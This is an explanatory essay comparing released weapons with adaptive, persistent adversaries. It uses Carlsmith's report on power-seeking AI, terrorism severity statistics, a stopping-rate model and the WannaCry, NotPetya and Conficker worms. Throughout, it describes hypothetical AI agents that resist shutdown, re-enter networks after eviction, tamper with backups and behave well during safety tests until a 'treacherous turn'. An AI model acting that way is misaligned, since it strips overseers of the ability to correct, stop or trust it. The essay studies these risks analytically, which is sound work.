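# Adaptive, persistent AI adversaries compared with fire-and-forget weapons

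## The difference between a weapon that is released and an adversary that responds

When a person or machine is still directing the cause of a disaster, it can change course as people fight it, while other causes of harm carry on regardless. Several writers on catastrophic risk, most of them concerned with artificial intelligence (AI), have argued that an adversary that responds does more damage in the end and is harder to recover from, even if its first attack is no more severe.

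Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a small group releases an engineered virus in one city and then does nothing more. How fast the virus spreads depends on its biology and on how people mix. When health officials trace contacts and close schools, the group does not alter the virus in response. The virus may mutate, and a mutant may evade a vaccine, but nobody designed the mutation to do so.

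In the other case, an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, breaks into a hospital's computer network and keeps running. It does little damage on the first day. On the second day, technicians close the account the agent used to get in. Its next login fails, so it gets back in with a password it copied the night before. The technicians wipe a server and restore it from a backup, but the agent has already tampered with the backup. After the first day, the health officials' problem may be growing fast, but it does not change in response to what they do, whereas the agent can adapt to each move the technicians make.

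### Terms

In this comparison, a *fire-and-forget weapon* is a tool whose behaviour does not change after release. Neither the tool nor its user adjusts to what defenders do. The term has a slightly different meaning for missiles, where it originated. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself after launch and follows its target if the target turns, so the crew does not have to guide it. Here, the term means only that nobody adapts the weapon to the defence. A missile may have countermeasures against decoys, but its engineers built them in before launch. If defenders use a decoy that the engineers did not foresee, the missile misses, and nobody improves it for a second attempt.

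An *adaptive persistent adversary* is an agent that stays active after its first act, observes countermeasures and changes its methods or targets in response. A *countermeasure* is anything defenders do to slow, stop or undo an attack once it has begun. The agent must be both adaptive and persistent. A program that tries the same stolen password every hour for a year is persistent but not adaptive. A burglar who finds the front door locked, climbs in at a window and never comes back adapts without persisting. The separate term *blind adaptation* describes how viruses and other things that evolve change through variation and selection, with no plan and no aim of doing harm.

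*Severity* is the total harm one event does, in deaths, money or lost capacity. It depends on two rates. The *growth rate*, g, is how fast the harm grows while the event continues. The *stopping rate*, h, is the chance per unit of time that defenders end the event for good. If h stays at one in ten per day, events last ten days on average, but about one in twenty lasts more than a month. If the harm grows throughout, those few events may account for most of the total. A distribution of severity has a *heavy tail* when events many times larger than the typical one are not vanishingly rare. The *tail exponent*, a, measures how quickly the chance of an event falls as its size increases, so a lower exponent means extreme events are more common.

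*Re-entry* is an adversary's return to a system after defenders have removed it. *Recovery* is the lasting return of damaged capacity to its earlier level. If workers rebuild a factory in March and bombers wreck it again in April, the workers have repaired the factory, but it has not recovered.

### Passive damage and active opposition

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examines whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It contrasts a power-seeking AI with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, whose damage can be severe but is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it does not try to avoid the clean-up. An AI agent that sought to keep its power would try to resist efforts to stop it, and might be more capable than the people making those efforts.

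Carlsmith has in mind a narrow class of systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as hacking, research or persuasion. They also make plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power. A forest fire can do great damage, but it is not in this class because it does not plan. Carlsmith grants that an AI system that does not seek power could still do a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits that harm, and it will not resist when people move to stop it. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it threatened everyone.

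An AI system can start working against people before it causes any harm. If a system with bad objectives could pursue them better after passing a safety test, it has a reason to behave well during the test, so a good result is weak evidence that it is safe. Aeroplanes may be dangerous, but they don't try to look safer than they are. Carlsmith's closest comparison is computer security, where defenders already have to think through an opponent's possible strategies. He treats whether AI systems will in fact deceive their testers as a separate question.

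The idea is older than Carlsmith's report. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), imagined an AI that its programmers can correct only while they are smarter than it is. After that, if it has the wrong goals, it "may actively resist our attempts to correct it" and will probably win. "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security", he wrote, and concluded that the one indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called the deceptive version a "treacherous turn", now the usual term and the one Carlsmith uses. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it has more to gain by misbehaving.

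Yudkowsky also used an analogy that helps explain why such an opponent is hard to block. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but can predict where the car will end up. If a road is closed, the friend takes different turns to the same destination. Contamination has no destination in that sense, so if its path is blocked, it stays put or seeps wherever the ground lets it.

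Carlsmith's report uses viruses on both sides of the contrast between a released weapon and a responding adversary. In a footnote, he allows that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to a power-seeking AI than contamination is, but adds that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Later, when discussing the stakes of error, he says that an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory is a better analogue than a failed bridge or a crashed plane, because it spreads and becomes harder to contain. Both remarks are fair, since an escaped virus grows like the AI agent he fears but doesn't respond as an adversary would. A reactor differs from an AI agent in both growth and responsiveness, so any difference found by comparing them could come from either. Epidemics and computer worms are better comparisons than reactors because their harm multiplies without anyone steering it.

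Beating a countermeasure does not always take a plan. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's account of an experiment with simulated organisms. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast they copied themselves, so his program measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. Both countermeasures failed, although nothing in the simulation intended to beat them. Evolution is still a limited adversary. Yudkowsky describes it as having no abstract intelligence and depending on random mutation and small steps, so it needs many generations, most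 of them failures, to find a workaround that a planner might see at once.

### The argument in steps

The case for expecting worse outcomes from an adaptive adversary has five steps:

1. Most of the harm in an attack comes after the first act, because harm takes time to spread or build up.
2. Countermeasures usually cut that harm short.
3. An adversary that observes countermeasures and changes in response makes them fail more often, which lowers the stopping rate h.
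4. With a lower h and the same g, more events run long enough to become extreme.
5. An adversary that is still active can undo repairs, so capacity that comes back does not stay back.

Only the fourth claim is arithmetic. How much heavier the tail becomes depends on the size of h relative to g, and models of terrorist attacks give the exact relation. The other four claims are empirical, and each can be false in a given case.

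Adaptation should make the most difference when the harm is slow enough to interrupt and the defenders have tools that would work against an adversary that didn't adapt. A single bomb does nearly all its harm in an instant, and adapting afterwards can't make the explosion larger. When nobody knows how to stop a harm, an adaptive adversary gains little by countering the defenders, because their chance of stopping it is already close to zero.

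The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that adaptation makes countermeasures fail more often. An adversary that keeps acting keeps leaving traces, and it needs hardware and a means of communication, which defenders can find and cut off. A released virus has no operator whose arrest would end the epidemic. An agent that copies itself slowly to escape notice also has a lower h and a lower g, which could raise or lower severity. Carlsmith expects systems that better foresee the consequences of their actions to make fewer mistakes that give them away, other things equal, but he notes that people's ability to detect bad behaviour can grow as well, and that less dangerous AI systems might help with monitoring.

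The claim about repairs also requires that striking again take less time or fewer resources than rebuilding. In July 2026, AI agents got back in after defenders had shut them out, but re-entry alone does not establish this. Defenders who can remove an intruder every time, faster than it does damage, may still recover.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to human extinction into three phases, with a layer of defence at each. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting. *Response* keeps it from growing to a global scale. *Resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out a long-term recovery. These distinctions help identify which part of a defence an adaptive opponent would wear down.

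They write the probability that a given risk ends in extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. (This g is a probability, not the growth rate.) If each is one in ten, p is one in a thousand. An opponent able to double both g and e would raise p to four in a thousand, even if catastrophes began no more often.

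Of the layers of defence, response is the most directly threatened by an adversary that adapts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a process that does great damage despite the response must either impede the response or have so much momentum that people can do nothing. Any weapon that spreads fast can have that momentum. An adaptive adversary is better at impeding the response, though other threats can do it too. A pathogen with a long incubation period can spread widely before anyone sees the danger, even if nobody hides it. But an agent can choose to hide for as long as hiding helps, then stop. The question doesn't arise for a large asteroid, because its effects are global from the start and there is no response for an opponent to defeat.

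Resilience is also harder to achieve against a deliberate adversary. A pandemic is a *vector risk* because it reaches people through others who carry it, so submarine crews or isolated peoples may escape it. An *agency risk* comes from a deliberate actor who is trying to reach everybody and can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. A sealed refuge works against a virus even if its address is public, but against an agent looking for survivors, its protection depends partly on keeping the address secret.

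The distinction between the two kinds of threat is less clear for prevention. Prevention happens before the attack, when the makers of a fixed weapon can also study the defences and design around them. The exception is an AI system that is already running while people test it, because it could adjust its behaviour to the tests.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote about extinction, but their layers also apply to smaller events. In the hospital, prevention is the locked account, response is evicting the intruder, and resilience is getting the wards running again and keeping them running. The scheme shows where adaptation would do damage but includes no estimate of how much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also say that the boundaries between layers are not crisp.

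### Who intends the harm

Their worked examples include terrorists who release an engineered pandemic and an AI agent that kills people before they can interfere with its objectives, a scenario they trace to Bostrom's 2014 book. They class the pandemic as malicious in origin, cascading in growth and a vector risk at the end. The AI agent differs on all three counts, being unforeseen in origin, growing by leverage (a few very large jumps) and ending as an agency risk. The virus and the hospital intruder are similarly mismatched, and such pairs can give the impression that people release things and AI systems adapt.

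But whether an attack responds to the defence is one question, and whether a person intends the harm is another. All four combinations occur, at least on paper:

| | Does not respond to the defence | Responds to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| People intend the harm | A group releases an engineered virus | Hackers keep working their way back into a company's network for months |
| An AI system's own objectives lead to the harm | A cleaning robot with badly chosen objectives kills the cat | An AI agent evades attempts to shut it down |

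The cat example comes from Carlsmith, who uses it to show that many failures of this sort would make a product unsellable. Such a robot is *misaligned*, meaning that its objectives lead it to do things its designers did not intend, but the harm is a single accident and the owner switches it off. People can run a persistent campaign without AI, and the same five steps apply to them. A person and an AI system can also adapt together, even if the AI system would not adapt on its own. For example, the person may choose the target and decide when to lie low while the AI system does the break-ins.

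The distinction between misuse and misalignment still affects what defenders can do. Police can arrest hackers, and governments can threaten or bargain with whoever pays them. The distinction also affects what has to be proved. Yudkowsky warned against inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. In his example, a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that ability does not show whether it would want to. Human attackers' motives are seldom in doubt. A record of hackers who keep coming back can therefore show how a responsive opponent affects a defence, but not that an AI system will become such an opponent of its own accord.

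## Terrorist and insurgent attacks: how the time before being stopped shapes severity

Terrorist and insurgent groups watch what governments do and change their plans in response. Death counts for terrorist attacks go back to 1968, which makes these groups the best-measured adversaries that learn. The counts are much better for single attacks than for whole campaigns, so they are more useful for judging how bad one attack can get than whether a place recovers.

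### Deaths per attack since 1968

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database that held more than 28,000 terrorist attacks in 187 countries by June 2006. Each entry is an attack on one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three entries. The paper covers only the 10,878 attacks that killed or injured someone, because reporting bias seemed least likely to affect those. Of these, 9,101 were fatal, with an average of about four deaths. The deadliest, on the World Trade Center, killed 2,749 people.

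The number of deaths per attack follows a *power law*, in which the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^(−α). The scaling exponent, α, determines how quickly frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. To show how this differs from a bell curve, Clauset and colleagues imagined that Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the real average. Most people would be tiny, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

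They estimated the power law's exponent, α, by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed deaths most probable. For deaths, α was 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. The fit covers only the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, about 6 per cent of the fatal attacks. Under a standard test of fit, the power law was plausible but the log-normal, another skewed distribution with a long tail, was not. They did not test every other heavy-tailed distribution.

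The published α describes the chance of an attack of exactly a given size. The tail exponent a describes the chance of an attack of at least that size and is always one lower, so here a is 1.38. This means attacks with at least ten times as many deaths are about 24 times rarer. Among 547 attacks, the fitted law predicts about 0.3 attacks at least as deadly as the one on the World Trade Center. One such attack in 38 years is somewhat unlucky, but it does not need a separate explanation.

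The exponent, α, varies by place and weapon. For deaths and injuries together, it was 2.02 in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 2.51 elsewhere. Attacks were less common in OECD countries, but the lower exponent means that a larger share of them were extreme. By weapon, α was 2.37 for firearms, 2.52 for explosives and 1.9 for fire. Chemical and biological attacks had the lowest value, 1.5, but there were only 19 of them and the casualty count for the largest was too high. For comparison, Clauset and colleagues also gave an α of 1.80 for wars.

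The conditions that make attacks more frequent don't seem to make them deadlier. Clauset and colleagues took a model that predicts the number of attacks from factors such as income, inequality and type of government, and refitted it to predict deaths. The highest death toll it predicted for any attack was below ten.

### Plots that grow until something stops them

One explanation for differences in severity is that a group that plans for longer can usually plan a deadlier attack, up to a limit set by its weapon, target or resources. But each step of the plan is another chance for the police to arrest someone or for the planners to give up. The planning for 11 September is thought to have begun in 1996. By contrast, the men who tried to bomb London on 21 July 2005 were apparently copying an attack from two weeks earlier, and none of their main charges went off.

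Clauset and colleagues derive a power law for severity by assuming that potential severity grows exponentially with planning time, while the share of plots that survive falls exponentially. They adapted the idea from Reed and Hughes (2002), whose *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* shows that any process that grows exponentially until it stops at a random moment produces a power law.

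Suppose the harm starts at S0 and grows at rate g, so that after time t it is S0·e^(gt). Defenders stop it at a constant rate h, so the chance that it is still going at time t is e^(−ht). The harm exceeds some level s only if the event lasts longer than ln(s/S0)/g. The chance of that is

P(harm > s) = e^(−h·ln(s/S0)/g) = (s/S0)^(−h/g)

The tail exponent a is therefore h/g, the stopping rate divided by the growth rate, and the published α equals 1 + h/g. If the model is right about terrorism, an α of 2.38 means that h is about 1.4 times g. (The formula printed by Clauset and colleagues has the ratio the other way up, apparently because they swapped two labels. Taken literally, it would make extreme attacks rarer when plots grow faster. Their conclusion that the two rates are roughly equal, with a slight advantage to the state, does not depend on the slip.)

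The average harm is S0·a/(a − 1) as long as a is above 1. As a falls towards 1, the average rises without limit, and when a is 1 or less, as it is for wars (a = 0.80), the average is infinite. Each event still does finite harm, but the average of the events on record keeps jumping as larger ones occur, so past losses become a poor guide to future ones.

A terrorist plot and an intruder in a hospital network fit the model slightly differently. Stopping a plot prevents the attack, while stopping an intruder leaves the harm it has already done. Planners can also end a plot's growth by attacking, so for plots h has to include the rate at which planners decide they are ready. The tail has the same form in both cases. But a plot grows before anyone is hurt, so the terrorism data do not support the claim that most harm comes after the first act. They are better evidence about what happens when an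 adversary has longer to work before someone stops it.

### A worked example

If an attack's harm doubles every 10 days, its growth rate g is 0.069 per day. If defenders need 5 days on average to contain it, h is 0.2 per day and a is about 2.9. If they need 20 days, h is 0.05 and a is about 0.72.

| Average time to containment | Tail exponent a | Median final harm | Chance of 10-fold growth | Chance of 1,000-fold growth | Average final harm |
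|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.9 | 1.3 × S0 | 0.13% | 2 in a billion | 1.5 × S0 |
| 10 days | 1.4 | 1.6 × S0 | 3.6% | 5 in 100,000 | 3.3 × S0 |
| 20 days | 0.72 | 2.6 × S0 | 19% | 0.7% | Infinite |

Increasing the average containment time from 5 days to 20 only doubles the median harm, from 1.3 to 2.6 times the starting level, but it makes thousand-fold growth about three million times more likely. Thousand-fold growth takes ten doublings, or about 100 days. Events almost never last that long when containment takes 5 days on average, but about one in 150 does when it takes 20.

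The change is barely noticeable in typical attacks. Most of the difference is in events too rare to show up in a short record, which makes it hard to learn from the first few incidents of a new kind. The average becomes infinite when containment takes more than about 14 days, the point at which h falls below g.

### When the rates change

The result depends on h and g staying constant, and adversaries and defenders both have reasons to change them.

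An intruder that hides by spreading slowly lowers the growth rate g along with the stopping rate h. If hiding halves both rates, the tail exponent a stays the same and the event takes twice as long to reach any given size. Hiding can even make extreme outcomes less likely. Suppose an attack's harm doubles every 10 days and defenders contain it in 5 days on average. If the attacker hides, so that harm doubles every 30 days and containment takes 10 days on average, the tail exponent rises from 2.9 to 4.3 and thousand-fold growth becomes about 20,000 times less likely. Hiding makes extreme outcomes more likely only if it reduces the stopping rate by a larger factor than the growth rate.

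Defenders also learn during an attack. In the earlier case, where containment takes 20 days on average, the chance of thousand-fold growth drops from 0.7 per cent to about 0.02 per cent if defenders understand the attack well enough after 30 days to double h. If h keeps rising, the tail becomes thinner than any power law, because the longest-running events face the best-prepared defenders. An adversary that learns faster than the defenders makes the tail thicker.

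The stopping rate can also seem to fall even when no group learns anything. Clauset and colleagues cite Hoffman's suggestion that counterterrorism catches the people who fail to learn from others' mistakes and leaves the most successful at large. If half of all plots face an h of 0.2 per day and the other half an h of 0.05, about 95 per cent of the plots that survive 20 days will be those with the lower h. The extreme events then come almost entirely from the groups that are hardest to stop.

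Total harm also has a ceiling, because a city has only so many people and a company only so many computers. If growth in the 20-day case stops at a thousand times the starting harm, the average falls from infinity to 22 times the starting harm. With a ceiling of a million times, the average is 166 times. The median is 2.6 times in both cases. When a is below 1, the average depends heavily on the size of the worst possible event, which is usually the least certain number.

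Reed and Hughes also analyzed versions of the model in which growth fluctuates at random instead of being steadily exponential, and these still produce power-law tails. When growth fluctuates like a share price, their equations give a tail exponent closer to 1 than h/g is, whether h/g is above or below 1. Erratic growth therefore makes extreme events more common when defenders have the advantage (h > g). The average severity still becomes infinite when h falls to the level of g.

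That generality makes the model hard to confirm. Reed and Hughes found power laws in the sizes of American towns, the frequency of surnames and the number of species in plant genera, where no opponent is trying to stop the growth. The model predicts a power law in terrorist deaths, but finding one doesn't show that the contest between police and attack planners produced it. Clauset and colleagues call theirs a toy model, and they don't measure how fast plots grow or how often the state stops them.

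A rival explanation is that armed groups merge and break up, and larger groups carry out deadlier attacks. Clauset and Wiegel (2009) developed a version of it in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*. They note that the power law holds within each type of weapon but not within each region or tactic. If one mechanism shaped every attack, the power law should hold within those categories too, although smaller samples could hide it. In the rival model, state pressure still limits severity, but by breaking up groups rather than interrupting plots.

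### A race between attacker and defender

So far, each rate has changed by itself. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) let the two sides affect each other in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph on cyberattacks in which both sides use AI agents. They work at the Federal Reserve, but the monograph gives only their own views.

Their attacker has a capability C, which grows in proportion to itself. The defender builds up prevention, P, which means removing ways to do catastrophic damage, for example by revoking a login or deleting a dangerous tool. Prevention slows the growth of capability, and capability wears prevention down by opening new routes of attack:

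dC/dt = C·(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξC

Here μ is how fast capability would grow without prevention, δ is how fast capability decays, and θ is how strongly prevention slows its growth. The defender adds prevention at rate π, and each unit of capability erodes prevention at rate ξ.

The two sides balance when C equals π/ξ and P equals ln(μ/δ)/θ, but the balance is unstable. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative numbers, it lies at a capability of 0.6 and a prevention level of 1.6. A dividing line runs through that point. Capability dies away if the starting levels are on one side of the line, but accelerates until the defender has no prevention left if they are on the other. Two attackers with almost equal capability at the start can therefore end up at opposite extremes if the line runs between them.

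In this model, detection is harder than prevention because it has to keep pace with the attacker's capability. Keeping h constant therefore costs more every year that the attacker improves. The total cost rises without limit as the growth rate of capability approaches the rate at which the defender discounts future costs.

Nagaraj and Lee did not fit their model to data, and the result depends a good deal on the assumption that the attacker's capability compounds while the defender adds prevention at a constant rate. They acknowledge that the defender's capability does not evolve separately. If AI also made defenders faster, π would rise and the attacker would need more capability to break away. The model gives reason to think that small early differences could matter a great deal, but we can't use it to determine whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

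### Do attackers actually learn?

Some of the best evidence comes from roadside bombs and ambushes in Afghanistan and Iraq. For each province, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, listed the days up to the summer of 2010 on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier, then measured the gaps between those days.

In many provinces the gaps shrank, with the nth gap roughly equal to the first gap multiplied by n^(−b). The values of b were scattered around 0.5. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the 25th gap is 20 days and the 100th is 10. Curves of this kind also describe how factories and surgical teams get faster with practice.

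Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern as a race in which each side keeps adapting to the other. They call it a Red Queen race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When the insurgents gain a lead, fatal days come more often. The value of b would be zero if the army matched every advance at once, and 1 or more if it did not adapt at all. They would expect a value of 0.5 if the lead rose or fell at random, with equal odds, after each fatal day.

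A b near 0.5 is weak evidence that the insurgents learned, because coin tosses can produce it without any learning. The gaps could also have shrunk because more fighters joined or more soldiers went on patrol. Johnson and colleagues argue that troop increases are an unlikely cause, because the timing of the increases fits the curves badly. But only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to analyse, and the missing ones are mostly places where the army stayed ahead or little fighting took place.

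The same data give better evidence that the defenders adapted. In the Iraqi provinces, the gaps between fatal days stopped shrinking at around the time of the American troop surge and then generally grew. In Afghanistan, later fatal days tended to be somewhat further apart than the early ones predicted. Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that the army was getting better at disrupting attacks.

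The curve also helps test the assumption of exponential growth. With b at 0.5, the number of fatal days grows roughly with the square of time, so a campaign that lasts twice as long has about four times as many. This is much slower than exponential growth, and with a constant stopping rate it gives a thinner tail than any power law. The number grows exponentially only when b reaches 1, the value for an army that does not adapt. An insurgency against an army that keeps adapting may therefore last for years without its harm growing as fast as the worked example suggests.

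*Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) reports that drone strikes, in which the stronger side attacks, depart from the usual patterns of insurgent attacks in both severity and timing. It attributes the difference to the state's almost complete control of that kind of conflict.

Over the longer run, terrorists' learning had little effect on the worst attacks. Clauset and colleagues found that attacks large enough to fall in the power-law tail came about every 7 days between 1977 and 1997 and about every 5 days between 1998 and 2006, a small difference given how much the intervals varied. The power law's exponent rose from about 2 to about 2.5 after 1998, which means fewer extreme events, but the database also began to include many more domestic attacks at that time. Bombings were an exception, as they caused more casualties over time. Otherwise the record looks like a long stalemate,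 in which either neither side learned much or each side cancelled out the other's gains.

### Moving to another target

Airport security is a clearer case of attackers responding to a countermeasure. Hijackings fell sharply when American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, as William Landes documented in a 1978 study. The policy was a clear success if measured only by hijackings.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) also looked at other kinds of attack. They used quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical method that tracks how several series move together and whether they shift when a policy begins. They found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricade themselves in with hostages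 increased.

According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that attackers replaced hijackings one for one with other attacks that were similarly hard to organise. Those replacements could be more or less harmful than the hijackings. In an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who switched from attacking facilities to attacking people may have carried out fewer attacks but done more harm to people.

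These findings rest on limited evidence. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counterterrorism research, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations. It accepts that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but says only that attackers may have shifted to other kinds of attack. The effects of security measures are also hard to isolate, because countries did not introduce them at random and other things changed in the same years.

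A fixed weapon could not have made this switch. Metal detectors would have stopped a device built only to get a gun onto an aircraft, and no kidnapping would have followed. When the attackers are people, a countermeasure raises h for one method and leaves it unchanged for the others. The outcome then depends on the best option the attackers have left, so average figures for a country's defences can look good while the tail hardly changes.

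Still, switching targets does not fully make up for better detection. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a target that defenders watch and one they cannot watch. Suppose the same effort does equal harm at either target at first, and doubling the effort at either one raises the harm there by about 40 per cent. If better detection halves the harm that a given effort does at the watched target, the attacker goes from an even split to putting 80 per cent of the effort into the unwatched one. Harm there rises by about a quarter, but total harm falls by about a fifth.

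Nagaraj and Lee stress the increase because, in their model, the unwatched route leads to irreversible damage across the financial system. By the same arithmetic, the countermeasure helps where the alternatives are no worse than the original method. The attackers were presumably already using their preferred method, so forcing them onto another usually helps, unless the new method is the one with the heavy tail in severity.

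### Deterring, infiltrating and bargaining with attackers

An adversary that responds to countermeasures can also respond to threats and offers, which may make it easier to stop than a weapon nobody controls. A government can persuade a group to give up, recruit one of its members as an informant or arrest its leaders.

*How Terrorist Groups End*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, found that most groups that had ended since 1968 did so because they joined a political process or because police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. Military force was rarely the main reason. Both common endings depended on the adversary being made up of people, who could accept a deal or be found.

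Economic models of terrorism rest on a similar idea. *The trade offs of counterterrorism policies* (2023) describes governments that make attacks harder, destroy a group's assets or make nonviolent action easier. Making nonviolent action easier works only on an adversary that can choose it. Landes's hijackers and the groups that entered politics may both have compared their options and taken the one that looked best. The flexibility that lets attackers get around a metal detector also lets governments influence what they choose.

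Good defences can discourage attackers from building up their strength. In another part of Nagaraj and Lee's model, the attacker decides how much to invest in new capability. If prevention halves the damage each unit of capability can do, the attacker builds only half as much, so total harm falls to a quarter. The model assumes that the attacker knows how good the defences are and cares about the return on effort, and some attackers do neither. This deterrent effect also doesn't apply to a released pathogen, which does not grow more slowly because people are well protected against it in some other way.

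Persistence is also risky for the attacker. The men who tried to bomb London on 21 July escaped at first, but the police later caught all of them. If defenders can use the time between attacks to find a group's members, h rises with every week the group stays active.

These options weaken the general case against adaptive adversaries, but they apply to some more than others. A group with a political demand can settle for part of it, while one that wants only to kill as many people as possible has little to trade. Arrests work best when a few people are hard to replace. Bargaining with an AI system would raise further problems, such as whether it wants anything people could safely give it. For human groups, the evidence suggests that responsiveness lowers h when it helps them dodge countermeasures and raises h when it gives governments a way to influence them. Which effect is larger depends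 on the group, and the severity data cannot separate the two.

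## Computer worms with and without operators

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Some worms run the same code until the last copy disappears, so they can't change in response to defenders. Others can, because they fetch new instructions from their operators, who can also use the infected machines together as a *botnet*, a network of computers under remote control.

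Nobody steered WannaCry or NotPetya once they were spreading, while the operators of Conficker and Emotet responded to what defenders did. Emotet spread mainly by email and was not a pure worm, but its operators ran it as a botnet. In all these cases, people adapted the malware by writing new versions. Malware that queries a language model while it runs came much later.

### One domain name against WannaCry

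On 12 May 2017, WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months before, and each infected machine searched for others that still had the flaw. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), the National Audit Office's report on the attack on Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS was not the specific target, but NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm that day. Hern (2017), covering the audit for the *Guardian*, reported that 19,500 appointments were cancelled, computers were locked at 600 doctors' surgeries, and five hospitals had to divert ambulances.

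That evening a security researcher halted the worm by registering a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned. Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact this name before encrypting anything, and went ahead only if it got no answer. Once a server answered, new copies shut themselves down, but files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted.

The countermeasure worked everywhere because every copy ran the same check. The attackers could have removed the check in minutes, but the copies already in circulation did not fetch updates. Edited versions that checked other domain names appeared over the next few days, and researchers registered those names too. Each edited version also had to start from a few machines while administrators were hurrying to install the patch.

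The stopping rate h was therefore close to zero for most of Friday and very high by night. Defenders can't count on such a rise with every fixed worm. WannaCry's developers had left in a way to switch it off from outside, which NotPetya lacked.

### NotPetya and the rebuilding of Maersk

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware but was a *wiper*, so victims who paid did not get their data back. It started in Ukraine and spread through the networks of multinational companies within hours. It could collect passwords from one machine and use them on the next, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company. The usual estimate of the worldwide damage, about $10 billion, is a round figure from the US government, not a sum of audited losses.

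One victim was the Danish shipping company Maersk, which handles one in seven of the world's containers. According to *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, which helped with the repair, the virus reached ports, offices and ships in more than 120 countries and infected more than 60,000 PCs. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. CIO Dive reported him as saying that such a rebuild would normally take at least six months, and that shipping volume fell by 20 per cent while the company worked almost without computers. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* puts the cost at $250 million or more.

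Ten days may not cover all of Maersk's recovery. *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reports Maersk's announcement that it could reopen its key applications on 3 July, six days after the attack. Deloitte gives five weeks for rebuilding the company's entire technology. The three figures probably describe different stages of the work, and even five weeks is a small fraction of six months.

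Maersk's recovery held because NotPetya's code did the same thing on every machine. Once staff knew how it spread, they could close those routes and rebuild. There was no intruder waiting to use an old password or damage a backup, as there was in the hospital example.

Rebuilding quickly might not have been enough against an attacker who came back. The strike took hours and the rebuild took at least ten days, so an attacker able to repeat the strike every week could have kept Maersk from ever finishing. NotPetya's makers may have had the skill to do this, but no public evidence suggests that they tried.

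### Conficker, move by move

Conficker's operators kept working on it for months after releasing it. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It rests mainly on interviews with 15 members of the coalition that fought the worm, so the defenders are largely judging their own work.

Microsoft issued an urgent patch for a Windows flaw on 23 October 2008. The Conficker worm began to exploit the flaw four weeks later, and about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January. For most of 20 November, sensors run by SRI International, a research institute, recorded about 3,000 infection attempts an hour, barely more than the usual background. The number began to rise at 6 pm and doubled on average roughly every three hours, reaching 115,000 by 9 am the next day.

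Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators could calculate the same list in advance and needed to register only one name, while defenders who worked out the calculation had to block all 250. The machines accepted only instructions with the operators' digital signature, so a researcher or a rival gang could not take over the botnet by owning one of the names.

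The worm's original version relied on a file from an outside website to work out where computers were, and it spread less effectively when the file moved. The second version, released on 29 December, carried its own copy. It also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, and it disabled popular antivirus programs. Its encryption included an algorithm that researchers had published barely two months earlier, a sign that the operators were following the security field closely.

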